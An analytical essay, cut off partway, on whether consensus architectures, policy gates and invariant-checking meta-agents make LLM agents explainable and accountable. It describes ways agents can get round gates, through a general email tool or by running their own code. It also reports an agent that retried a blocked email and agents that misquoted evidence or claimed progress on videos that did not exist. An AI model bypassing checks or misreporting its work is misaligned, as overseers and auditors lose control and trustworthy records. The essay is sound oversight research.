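# Can explainability and accountability be designed into LLM-based systems by architecture?

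## What the claim says and what it depends on

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. An LLM-based agent is a system in which the model also chooses steps towards a goal and acts on the outside world through tool calls. A tool call is a short structured request, such as "look up this customer" or "send this email", which ordinary software carries out before returning the result to the model. The orchestration is the program code around the model that determines which component runs when and what input each one receives.

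Many designers divide LLM-based systems into a generator and a checker. The generator, which is a model or an agent, produces a candidate output or proposes an action. The checker, which may be another model, a rule engine or a person, accepts, changes or rejects it, and the system records both steps. This division is attractive because when one model supplies both the decision and the justification, the user has nothing to compare either with.

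Some designers go further and hold that the division itself makes a system explainable and responsible. Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, offer guidance for building agents that are "responsible and explainable by construction". In their design, several models answer independently and another consolidates their answers. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a narrower field, that in some problem domains the right architecture provides "a semantic guarantee of safety". Architecture here means the rules about what types of agents can exist, what each can see and do, how they communicate and how the system's state changes. The same paper sensibly advises builders to wrap each agent in a governance layer that watches for the behaviour the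 architecture rules out, which suggests that the guarantee rests on assumptions a builder may fail to meet.

### Explanations, records and liability

An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output, given to someone who needs it. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interpretability, or insight into a model's internal mechanisms, from explainability, the capacity to give reasons that are meaningful to the person relying on the output. Different people need different explanations. A developer debugging an agent's planning wants to see its intermediate reasoning and decision points, while someone who receives a recommendation wants to know why the system made it and what it means for them.

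Either kind of account can be false. An explanation is faithful when it names the factors that actually produced the output. For example, a model might tell a recruiter that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If the real reason was a two-year gap in the applicant's employment, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

An execution trace is the stored record of a run: inputs, intermediate outputs, tool calls, decisions and approvals. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back through that trace to its inputs and to the components that handled it. An output can be perfectly traceable even if the trace explains little about it. For example, the trace may show that the model received twelve documents and returned "reject" without showing which documents mattered. It also doesn't show that the rejection was right. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a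 review of 122 studies of accountability in LLM applications, notes that logs in general record that a system produced something without establishing that it was correct.

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge what happened, which requires more than traceability. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides auditability into five dimensions, one of which is the integrity of the evidence. A log in an ordinary database table that the operator can edit undetected may let the operator's own engineers trace every output, but an outsider has little reason to trust it.

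Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost or penalty for a harm. A party can be liable even if no one can explain why the harm happened. For example, a delivery firm's routing agent might send a van into a flooded underpass, destroying the goods inside. If the contract makes the firm pay for lost goods whatever the cause, the firm has to pay even if neither it nor the customer ever learns why the agent chose that road.

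In the reverse hypothetical case, a company offers a free agent that summarises public records, and it signs and stores every step the agent takes. One summary wrongly describes a man as bankrupt. The system is auditable, because an outsider with the log could establish exactly how this happened. But nobody has to answer for the error, because the terms of use exclude complaints, no regulator has jurisdiction, and nobody at the company is assigned to read the log.

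### Accountability as a relation

The second company lacks accountability, a concept whose standard analysis comes from public administration. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

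Scholars have disputed whether that last element belongs in the definition, since one could argue that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to sanction but can still be very effective in getting redress. On this view, transparency falls short of accountability because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

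Much of the confusion in technical writing comes from a second, looser sense of "accountability". Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The looser sense is the virtue, where "accountable" is a term of praise close to "well governed". Bandara and colleagues use it in roughly this way when they list accountability beside robustness, bias mitigation and policy compliance among what an agent's governance should ensure. A designer can build towards the virtue, but the mechanism needs a forum, which orchestration code cannot create. An organisation can also design roles and duties, but it does so through contracts, job descriptions and law.

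It is also a mistake to count every checker as a means of accountability. A checker that blocks a wrong payment exercises control, which can operate before anything happens, but nobody has yet had to answer for the result. Accountability is mainly retrospective. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places it after the fact, even when policy-makers anticipate it and adjust their conduct.

LLM systems also bring an acute form of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty outsiders have in working out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Chaturvedi and colleagues count among the contributors the provider of the underlying model, the party that adapts it, the application developer, the organisation that deploys it and the professional who signs off its output. Records help outsiders tell these contributions apart. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system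 can be accountable without auditability. This is close to a truism on their definition of accountability, which is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. It does not hold in general on Bovens's definition, because a forum can treat the whole organisation as the actor and call it to account for the outcome without first finding the individual or model at fault. Bad records make the forum's questioning shallow, so it learns little about the conduct it is judging, though it can still impose consequences.

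### What "by construction" means

A system has a property by construction if its structure guarantees the property in every run where the stated assumptions hold. Ten thousand successful test runs do not establish this, because they support only a claim about how often the property holds.

Suppose a system gives the password for its payment tool only to the checker. No payment can then go out without the checker's approval, whatever the generator writes, as long as no other copy of the password exists and the tool really does require it. The checker can still approve an incorrect payment. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for authorising agents' tool calls, in which a monitor checks each call before execution. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy omits. If an attacker has corrupted an address directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve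 the wrong address.

The idea has a long history. Accountants call it separation (or segregation) of duties. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines this as not letting one individual control all critical stages of a process, and the Texas Comptroller says that ideally nobody should be able both to enter a payment and to release it. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the principle to computer security, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. Computer security already had a related idea, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air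 Force, set three requirements for it: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Under privacy by design, which applies the same general idea to personal data, engineers build protection into a system from the start instead of adding it later.

Two of these earlier ideas are weaker when applied to LLMs. Separation of duties protects a firm against fraud because two clerks would have to conspire to commit it. Two models can fail together without conspiring, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake. Errors that models share more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors. The reference monitor depends on being small, and Anderson judged an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too large to qualify. An LLM has billions of parameters, so using one as a reference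 monitor does not give it a reference monitor's guarantees, though a short set of fixed rules in the same position might have them.

Designers put the separation in four main places:

- Several models answer the same question and a consolidating model produces the final output, as in the design of Bandara and colleagues.
- A policy gate, a checker made of fixed rules that every action must pass before it takes effect, stands between the agent and its tools: *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) needs no LLM in the final decision and leaves ownership of the policy with accountable humans, while *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) builds its gate explicitly on the reference monitor.
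- An independent reviewer, human or model, examines the work; *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes the verification that yields evidence about a run from the governance that settles what the system may do with that evidence.
- A protected log keeps the trace out of reach of silent editing, in the stronger versions by chaining entries together cryptographically or by signing them, as Nian and colleagues describe.

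### A refused claim and five premises

An invented case helps test the claim. A homeowner asks an insurer for 8,400 euros after water ruins a kitchen floor. The policy covers sudden escapes of water but excludes gradual seepage. The insurer's LLM agent reads the claim form, the photographs and a plumber's report, fetches the policy wording through a tool call, and proposes a refusal because the damage was gradual. A second model reviews the proposal and agrees. A policy gate holds every refusal above 5,000 euros until a claims handler approves it. The handler approves this one, and the insurer sends a letter citing the seepage exclusion. A log stores the run. However, the plumber's report says that a pipe joint burst, and also mentions in passing some old stains on the wall.

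The insurer's system has a generator, two kinds of checker, a human approver, a log and a stated reason. A case study could show that such a system runs and what records it produces. The conclusion that the refusal is explained and that somebody is accountable for it depends on five further premises, which need different kinds of evidence.

**The checker catches the generator's errors.** In the kitchen case it did not, perhaps because both models gave the same weight to the same stains. What matters is how often the checker accepts wrong outputs, which its overall accuracy does not reveal. If the generator and the checker each misjudge 5 percent of claims and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 25 claims in 10,000. If the checker instead errs on half of the claims that the generator gets wrong, both are wrong on 250, even though each model's overall accuracy is unchanged. Only controlled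 experiments can measure this, because researchers must know the right answers to count how many of the generator's wrong ones the checker accepts.

**The reviewer's verdict is binding, and no proposal can bypass it.** This would fail if, for example, the orchestration code had a time-out that let a proposal proceed without review whenever the reviewing model took longer than thirty seconds. On a busy day, many refusals would never be reviewed. Because this condition is structural, proof is the natural evidence for it. But a proof concerns a model of the system, and Anderson already required showing separately that the system as built conforms to the model. The insurer therefore needs to inspect the code, the passwords and the exceptional paths as well as the diagram.

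**The record is complete and unaltered.** Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Its log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first email, the agent retried with different content, and a human approved the second version. An auditor with only that log cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or evaded it. A smaller omission can be just as damaging. If the insurer's log has no field for the time of the handler's approval, the other entries cannot show whether approval came before the letter, however many there are. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that when every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule requires, nobody can determine from the record whether the system complied. Signatures do not fix this, because they protect only what somebody chose to record. Suitable evidence would come from a reconstruction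 test, in which an outsider uses only the record to try to recover events that the testers already know, and from attempts to alter the record without being detected.

**The record states the real reasons.** The log may contain everything the generator wrote about seepage and still omit the cause of the refusal. Perhaps the homeowner's file showed two earlier claims, and these led to the refusal. One can test this by removing the earlier claims, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the agent again, several times if its outputs vary. If the refusals turn into payments, the letter left out something that mattered. Such controlled experiments provide evidence about faithfulness that reading the log cannot. Agreement between models is no substitute, because three models may all write "seepage" for reasons that appear in none of their outputs.

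**Someone can understand the record and must act on it.** The homeowner needs to learn which exclusion the insurer applied and what evidence might reverse the decision. The handler needs the plumber's report next to the proposal, and enough time to read it. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which the reviewer interrogates the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off, and report repeated warnings in the literature that overload and fluent output turn substantive review into ceremonial sign-off. User studies can show which kind of review a given screen and workload produce. But whether the insurer has to reopen the file when the homeowner objects depends on statutes, contracts and standards, and on how courts, ombudsmen and regulators apply them. The evidence on this obligation to act is thin. Of the aspects of accountability that Chaturvedi and colleagues coded in their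 122 studies, enforcement and redress received the least attention.

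## The consensus architecture and its five case studies

Bandara, Hewa and colleagues state the claim most plainly in their December 2025 paper on consensus-driven reasoning, which applies one architecture to podcast scripts, muscle reflexes, gum disease, psychiatric diagnosis and radio signals. The paper includes the prompts and examples of the models' output, so readers can check the claims against them.

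### How the design works

The system handles every request in the same order:

1. The orchestration builds a prompt from the task and its context, and sends the identical prompt to several models, typically three from different developers.
2. Each model writes a draft alone, without seeing the other models' drafts.
3. The orchestration collects the drafts and keeps all of them.
4. It places the drafts in a second prompt and sends this to another model, the reasoning agent.
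5. The reasoning agent compares the drafts and writes the final output. It alone has the authority to decide.

The models in the first step are generators, and the reasoning agent is a checker. Unusually for a checker, it writes the final text itself instead of only accepting or rejecting what it receives.

The authors base their case for explainability on the shared input. All the models receive the same material, so any difference between their drafts must come from the models. Agreement suggests that the answer doesn't depend on one model's quirks, while disagreement shows where the case is uncertain and gives readers alternatives to inspect. The authors argue that responsibility comes from central control, because if one component makes every decision, designers can put their rules, such as "add no new facts", in one place and auditors know where to look.

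The argument about disagreement does not account for chance. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the podcast system, includes code that sets each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The temperature is 0.1 for Gemini and 1 for the other two generators. At 1, a model can easily disagree with its own earlier answer, so one would have to run each model several times to learn whether a difference between two drafts reflects the models or chance.

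Even a genuine disagreement shows only where the models differ, not why any of them answered as it did. It can help explain the last step, in which the reasoning agent consolidates their answers. For example, "The final grade is 2 because two of the three models gave a 2" is a good explanation of that step, provided the agent actually followed the majority.

The rules for central control are sentences in the reasoning agent's prompt. Models often follow such instructions, but the architecture does not guarantee that they will.

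### A checker that sees only the drafts

In the podcast case, the system collects news articles on a topic (in the printed example, a federal immigration operation in Charlotte, North Carolina), and three models each turn them into a script for two presenters. The reasoning agent then merges the three scripts. Its prompt lists only the topic and the drafts as inputs, so the agent can check the drafts against each other but not against the articles. If all three models misread an article in the same way, the agent cannot detect the error. In their practical guide, Bandara and colleagues nevertheless describe this step as grounding the final script "strictly in the content extracted from the web".

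The consensus paper also states that the agent retains only information that the drafts consistently support, but the printed drafts contradict this. The final script mentions social media videos of arrests and a Saturday start, both of which appear only in the OpenAI model's draft. It omits a warning from immigration advocates about racial profiling, which appears only in the Llama model's draft. The prompt permits the inclusions because it allows a fact from a single draft if it fits the topic and conflicts with nothing. But the racial profiling warning seems to meet that condition too, and the system gives no reason for omitting it. Without the articles, a reader can't tell whether Llama invented the warning or the other two models missed it.

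Listeners get even less information about sources. The authors instruct the generators and the reasoning agent to omit citations and attribute facts to "reports" or "updates". This is natural for speech, but it prevents anyone without access to the system's stored material from tracing a statement in the published script to a particular article.

The guide's code has two further problems. The reasoning agent runs on the same OpenAI model as one of the generators, so that model helps to judge its own draft and may miss errors it made. The generator labelled "Anthropic" runs a Llama model, which Meta makes, and the reasoning agent's prompt repeats the wrong label. If the log repeated it too, anyone investigating an error in the Llama model's draft would start with the wrong company.

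Three of the other cases involve images, and in these the checker may have even less information to work from. In the reflex case, a clinician stimulates a nerve electrically and records the muscle's response as a waveform. Three vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, interpret a picture of the waveform, and the reasoning agent reconciles their interpretations. Bandara and colleagues name gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, as the reasoning agent. They list the waveform among its inputs, as they do the dental photograph and the picture of the radio signal in the other two cases. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both versions of gpt-oss as text-only. If gpt-oss did the consolidating, its only information about each picture was the text the generators had written.

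*Standardization of Neuromuscular Reflex Analysis* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the reflex system, supports the same conclusion. Its prompt template for the reasoning agent has slots only for the three models' outputs. An agent given only those outputs can notice that two models disagree about a waveform, but it can't look at the waveform to see which is right.

### Gum disease, tooth by tooth

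The dental case is the most informative because it includes an expert's grades next to the models'. Dentists number teeth with two digits. The first gives the quarter of the mouth (1 and 2 are in the upper jaw, 3 and 4 in the lower), and the second counts outwards from the middle. The grades for gum inflammation run from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A dash in the table means the expert or model listed nothing for that tooth.

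| Tooth | Expert | Pixtral | Qwen2 | Llama | Reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (upper) | – | – | – | 3 | 3, doubted |
| 13 (upper) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 (upper) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 (upper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 (upper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 (upper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, partial agreement |
| 23 (upper) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 43 (lower) | 3 | – | – | 3 | 3, less reliable |
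| 42 (lower) | 3 | – | – | 2 | 2, less reliable |
| 41 (lower) | 3 | – | – | 2 | 2, less reliable |
| 31 (lower) | 2 | – | – | 2 | 2, less reliable |
| 32 (lower) | 3 | – | – | 3 | 3, less reliable |
| 33 (lower) | 2 | – | – | 2 | 2, less reliable |

Pixtral graded all six inflamed upper teeth correctly, Qwen2 five and Llama four. At tooth 13, Qwen2 and Llama both gave a 2 where the expert gave a 1, and the reasoning agent adopted their grade. Its grades for the six teeth therefore matched both Qwen2's and a simple majority vote, and were worse than Pixtral's. The majority was right at tooth 22, where Llama was the outlier, and the reasoning agent correctly treated Llama's severe grade at tooth 14 as doubtful, since the expert did not list that tooth. Following the majority was a defensible policy because nobody could have known in advance that Pixtral would be the model to trust on this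 photograph.

The lower-jaw result is more worrying because all four severely inflamed teeth are there. Only Llama reported on that jaw. It identified all six inflamed teeth, graded four correctly and graded the other two one step too low. The reasoning agent lowered its confidence because the other models reported nothing there, calling the lower-jaw findings "less reliable due to model disagreement". But Pixtral and Qwen2 had written nothing about the lower jaw, which is not disagreement, and their drafts do not show whether they judged those gums healthy or failed to examine them. The final report therefore gave a high-confidence diagnosis of mild-to-moderate inflammation in the upper jaw and put the most severe disease in its low-confidence part.

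The reasoning agent did recommend that a clinician review the lower jaw or take further images before confirming the diagnosis. A dentist who followed that advice would probably have found the inflammation. But the safeguard is then the dentist, and it works only if the dentist has time to act on a warning attached to the system's lowest-confidence finding.

The reasoning agent also missed a mistake that could be caught without dental knowledge. Llama's list for the lower jaw includes tooth 13, an upper tooth, and the agent copied the entry without comment. A fixed rule could have rejected it, since all adult lower teeth have numbers beginning with 3 or 4. Another rule could have caught the missing lower-jaw section, because the printed prompt asks each generator for one. The prompt also asks for a short justification for every grade, but none of the three printed drafts contains any. A reader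 can see that the models differed at tooth 13 but can't compare their reasons.

### A diagnosis and a radio signal

In the psychiatric case, the generators read a short conversation in which a patient describes having flashbacks after an accident and avoiding driving and loud noises. Llama and Mistral answered post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which matches the reference diagnosis, and Qwen answered "Unknown". The reasoning agent chose the majority answer.

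The final answer was correct, but the prompts undermine the paper's stated aim of exposing uncertainty. Bandara and colleagues instruct the generators not to express uncertainty unless no diagnosis in the psychiatric manual applies, and to output only the name of a disorder and its code. Under those instructions, "Unknown" should mean that no diagnosis fits, which is a substantial dissent, but the reasoning agent is instructed to treat it as a sign of lower confidence. The agent then suggested that Qwen might be more cautious or might need more symptoms. Qwen's draft was a single word, so it provides no evidence for or against that explanation.

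The agent's reasoning has gaps too. It wrote that the manual requires some symptoms from each category, and it listed negative changes in thinking or mood and changes in arousal among the categories, but the patient mentions neither. It also wrote that the conversation doesn't specify how long the symptoms had lasted, information needed to rule out acute stress disorder, a similar condition confined to the first month after a trauma. It chose PTSD anyway, partly on the grounds that PTSD "typically lasts longer". A psychiatrist reading this text could spot both problems, so keeping it is useful whether or not it records what determined the answer. OpenAI warns that the step-by-step reasoning gpt-oss writes before answering can contain made-up content, and advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered. OpenAI also states that the models are not intended for diagnosing disease.

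It is also unclear which model did the reasoning, since the label beside the printed text names OpenAI's o3 and the caption names gpt-oss. The same figure appears in an earlier paper, *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the generators were fine-tuned (trained further on examples from the field). The paper includes a sample record to show the format of the training data, and that record is this same conversation, with the answer included. If it was in the training set, the case tests the models' memory more than their ability to diagnose.

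That earlier paper also shows how fine-tuning changed the drafts. Before fine-tuning, the drafts already pointed to the right disorder in all six printed examples. They also listed symptoms and related them to diagnostic criteria, and Mistral's included a warning that the conversation could give only a preliminary indication. Afterwards, the drafts contained little more than the name of a disorder and, usually, a code. Bandara and colleagues count this as a gain in precision, which it may be for filling in a form. But a design that relies on comparing drafts for its explanations loses a good deal when the drafts no longer contain reasons.

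The radio case is the clearest failure of the reasoning agent, and readers can see it without expertise. The system turns a radio signal into a picture and has three models classify it, so that a security team can spot suspicious transmissions. The printed predictions are "SSVT unknow" from Pixtral, "SSVT unknow" from Qwen, and "unknown" from Llama. The Qwen and Llama predictions also end in leftover formatting markers.

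The reasoning agent reported Pixtral's and Llama's answers more or less correctly. But it dropped the word that made Qwen's answer the same as Pixtral's, wrote that Qwen "just says 'SSVT'", and described Qwen as confident. It then stated that SSVT stands for "Sudden Signal Variation Transient", although none of the three predictions explains the abbreviation and the authors had instructed the agent not to bring in outside knowledge. Later, the agent suggested checking whether SSVT is a standard term. It finally leaned towards SSVT, but called this tentative and recommended further analysis.

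All three models had written some form of "unknown". Bandara and colleagues explain that when several models classify a signal as unknown, the system labels it anomalous with high confidence, but it did not do so in their printed example. The agent's conclusion may have been sensible if "SSVT unknow" is a label from the training data with a meaning of its own. The paper includes no correct answer for this signal, so readers can't tell whether the conclusion was right. Either way, the agent misreported its evidence, which is a serious fault in the component that is supposed to make the decision auditable.

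### Failures during construction

Some of this group's most useful evidence comes from problems they had while building the podcast system. In an early version, one agent had a tool to extract the text of a web page and another to send a copy to outside storage for audit. Bandara and colleagues report in the practical guide that the agent often used only one of the tools, used them in the wrong order, or used neither, especially when the input was long. A copy that an auditor would later need could therefore go missing because the designers had left the record-keeping to a model.

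Another agent had to write instructions for a video and then generate it. It sometimes invented file locations or reported progress on videos that did not exist. An investigator relying on those messages would have reconstructed events that never happened.

The authors' repairs differ in strength. For the audit copies, they gave each tool to its own agent, and they report that the missed calls stopped. The published repair still depends on an agent calling its tool, so it makes omissions rarer but does not rule them out. For publishing the finished script to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing files, they first let an agent choose among general-purpose tools, then gave it a single dedicated tool, and finally removed the agent and had the orchestration code call the publishing function directly. That code calls the function whenever it reaches that line, regardless of what a model has written.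 A direct call would have been the better choice for the audit copies too, given how important it is to keep the record.

### What designers' case studies can show

Bandara and colleagues conclude from the five cases that their architecture "consistently improved robustness by mitigating single-model failure modes", and that it reduces bias and strengthens trust compared with single-model systems. They report no count of cases, single-model scores or user ratings to support these comparisons. Their only systematic comparison with other people's systems is a table of ticks and crosses that they assigned themselves. They say they emphasised properties such as traceability and reproducibility over accuracy. That is a reasonable priority, but these properties can be measured too. To test reproducibility, one could submit the same dental photograph twenty times and count how often the final grades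 change.

The group also had the data to count errors. One earlier paper by Bandara and colleagues describes about 2,000 psychiatric records, and another describes about 1,200 reflex records. The group set aside a sixth of each dataset for testing, roughly 330 and 200 records. Both papers present training curves and individual examples, but neither reports accuracy on the test records. Both also give the same training time, 1,627 seconds, and the same memory use, although one concerns text models and the other vision-language models trained on a different dataset. Presumably at least one set of figures is a copying error.

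Related work normally reports quantitative results. In its review of other medical systems, the psychiatric paper cites DrHouse's accuracy gain of up to 18.8 percent over baseline models, along with ratings from patients and clinicians. For radio signals, *When Does Multimodal AI Help?* (2026) cites an earlier project in which fine-tuned vision-language models identified 57 types of signal modulation with over 90 percent accuracy. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't measure how well the consensus architecture performs, but they do show that researchers can measure performance on tasks of this kind.

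Simple statistics show how much the missing counts matter. If a system made no errors on 330 randomly chosen records, we could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below about 1 percent. One correct answer on one randomly chosen record would, at the same confidence level, rule out only error rates above 95 percent. Designers also tend to print examples that show the system working rather than choosing at random, so a printed success is weak evidence of how often the system works.

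Printed failures are better evidence, for the same reason. The authors did not select the radio example to embarrass their design, so it is hard to dismiss as a hostile test. One instance shows that a reasoning agent can misquote a draft, but not how often this happens. Case studies are also good evidence that a design can be built. The authors connected models from several developers, ran the system on five very different tasks and published enough detail for others to learn from their mistakes.

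The architecture helps readers find some of its faults. They can catch the misquotation of Qwen only because the system kept Qwen's draft. The final dental report states that only one model covered the lower jaw, and that the grades for teeth 12, 13 and 23 varied slightly between 1 and 2. But only the drafts show that, of those three teeth, the models gave different grades only for tooth 13, and that Pixtral's was the lower. The drafts would be less helpful in a clinic, where there is usually no expert's answer to compare them with. A dentist would see that the models differed on tooth 13 but would have to examine the gum to learn which was right.

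We also can't tell from the cases what causes any improvement. The medical systems combine three fine-tuned models with a reasoning agent, but the printed before-and-after comparisons cover only the fine-tuning of individual models, so the reasoning agent's contribution is untested. Isolating it would require at least comparing the full system with the best single model and with a plain majority vote, using the same models and records. In the reflex and dental cases, the reasoning agent's prompt also allows an expert's observation as an optional input. A researcher running the comparison would have to withhold that observation, because it could give the agent the answer.

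*Flowr* (2026) makes the same claim about a system for managing supermarket supply chains. The system also combines several models with a central reasoning model, and the paper credits this arrangement with "ensuring responsible and explainable AI behavior" at every stage. The system adds human oversight and logs the agents' interactions. Both additions are sensible, but a supermarket deciding whether to rely on the reasoning model would still want to know how many bad orders it stops and how many good ones it makes worse.

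## What proofs and fixed rules can guarantee

The consensus architecture keeps its rules in the prompt, whereas a policy gate puts them in ordinary program code that must approve each tool call before it runs.

The agent has to submit a typed action, meaning a named operation with fixed fields such as a claim number or an amount in euros, so that the gate can compare it with its rules. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei, which intercepts each tool call and reduces it to the actor, the action and its target. A rule engine checks these against the policy, and the software then either runs the call or returns a refusal to the agent. If no rule covers the call, or the engine crashes or times out, the call does not run.

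For the kitchen claim, the insurer's gate could work like this:

1. The agent proposes the action "refuse claim", with the claim number and the ground "gradual seepage".
2. The gate looks up the claimed amount, 8,400 euros, in the claims database.
3. It applies the rule that a refusal above 5,000 euros needs a claims handler's approval. It finds no approval for this proposal and holds the action.
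4. The handler approves, and the system stores the approval against this exact proposal.
5. The gate checks again, finds the approval and releases the letter.

In step 2, the gate does not rely on the agent for the amount. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates that likewise use facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. The model therefore cannot get past a gate by inventing an approval, though a user can still lie.

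The insurer can now be sure that no large refusal goes out without approval, provided the gate meets two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Every refusal must pass through the gate, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it or the database it reads. If the agent also has a general email tool, it can send a refusal directly to the homeowner, bypassing the rule. The rules must also be correct. An agent that offers the homeowner 50 euros in full settlement has not refused the claim, so the rule as written lets the offer through.

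The correctness of the rules is the hardest of these conditions to check, because nobody has a formal version of the insurer's intentions to compare the rules with.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A gate that looks at one action at a time cannot enforce some rules. Suppose an agent may read a customer database and may also email people outside the company. Either action alone is harmless, but a database read followed by an external email could leak customer data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a policy as a function with four inputs:

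π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that s\* would violate the policy. An ordinary permission list is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

For the email example, the gate gives each data source a sensitivity level and stores the highest level the agent has read. When the agent proposes an external message, the function returns the stored level divided by the maximum level. An agent that has read level 3 data on a scale up to 4 gets a score of 0.75. The rule needs only the stored level, so the gate doesn't have to reread the path each time. The rule is crude because it doesn't take the content of the email into account. The agent gets the same 0.75 for sending the customer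 list as for confirming a lunch.

Kaptein and colleagues require the scoring function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can recompute the score. But a reproducible score isn't necessarily a meaningful probability. In their own company's product, the scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. Their formula for combining policies, 1 − ∏(1 − π), gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two rules that each give an email 0.5 for the same problem would combine to 0.75.

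Path rules are also easy to get wrong. One of the paper's examples blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. As written, one approval allows every later external action in the task, so a person who approved a harmless first email would also have allowed a second one they never saw. The insurer's gate avoids this by tying each approval to one proposal.

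The paper reports no experiments, but its central point doesn't need any, because checking a rule about a sequence of actions requires information about that sequence. A real gate may not receive every action, though. An agent that can run its own code might bypass the gate and contact the email server directly. Kaptein and colleagues call complete interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

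### What Agentic Redux proves

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, by Aaron Sterling, presents an architecture called Agentic Redux and proves theorems about it. Agents propose changes, and a single component, the meta-agent, decides on them. Despite its name, the meta-agent is a fixed checklist and does not use an LLM.

Sterling's opening example is a system with a budget of $100,000. One agent tries to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they cost $105,000. If each agent has access only to its own part of the system, both purchases may go through. The meta-agent has access to the total and can stop whichever purchase comes second.

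The budget limit is an invariant, a statement that must always be true of the system's recorded state. When an agent proposes a change, the meta-agent computes the state that would result and checks it against every invariant. It commits the change if all of them hold, and otherwise rejects it or passes it to a human.

The main theorem follows by induction. The recorded state satisfies the invariants at the start. Only an approval can change it, and the meta-agent approves a new state only after checking that it satisfies them. So no sequence of proposals can lead to a state that breaks an invariant, even if the models hallucinate or an attacker controls them. An LLM wrote about 90 percent of the appendix containing the formal proofs, under Sterling's direction, but this argument is short enough to check by hand.

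A second theorem states that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log and that no entry ever changes. The entry for a rejection names the invariant that the proposal would have broken. This explanation is faithful by construction, because failing that check caused the rejection. The entry for an approval contains the action and the time, but its reason field is empty. An auditor can learn that the purchase broke no rule, but not why the agent wanted to make it. According to Sterling's introduction, each approval also logs the new state and a proof that the invariants hold, but the formal definition of a log entry has no field for either. An auditor could still recompute the state by replaying the actions.

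These theorems are useful only if their assumptions hold. The starting state must be valid, and only the meta-agent may change it. The invariants must express the real policy, and the surrounding software must record outside events correctly. Sterling explicitly leaves badly specified invariants and the surrounding software out of scope.

One of the paper's applications shows why the recording matters. Arizona's public health insurance programme limits how many definitive drug tests it covers. It covers three in 90 days for patients who have been abstinent for over 90 days, and one every seven days for those in their first 30 days. In Sterling's example, a patient in the first group has a definitive test on March 23. On March 26 a simpler test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another definitive test. The programme won't pay for it, because the positive result has moved him into the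 second group and his last definitive test was only three days earlier. A meta-agent with access to the result can catch this. If the lab enters the result a day late, the meta-agent will approve a test that the programme won't pay for, even though every invariant holds in the recorded state.

Both applications in the paper also have a human supervisor, the counselor, who can commit changes that break the invariants. According to the introduction, the guarantee still holds with a counselor, but the later discussion adds the condition that every change the counselor makes preserves the invariants. The theorem therefore does not protect the clinic from a mistaken human override, although the override will appear in the log.

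The theorem also covers only safety, meaning that bad things don't happen. A meta-agent that rejected every proposal would satisfy it perfectly.

### How gates perform in tests

*VeriWeave Govern* includes the most informative test of a gate. The gate denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the action for human review if a rule requires it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions.

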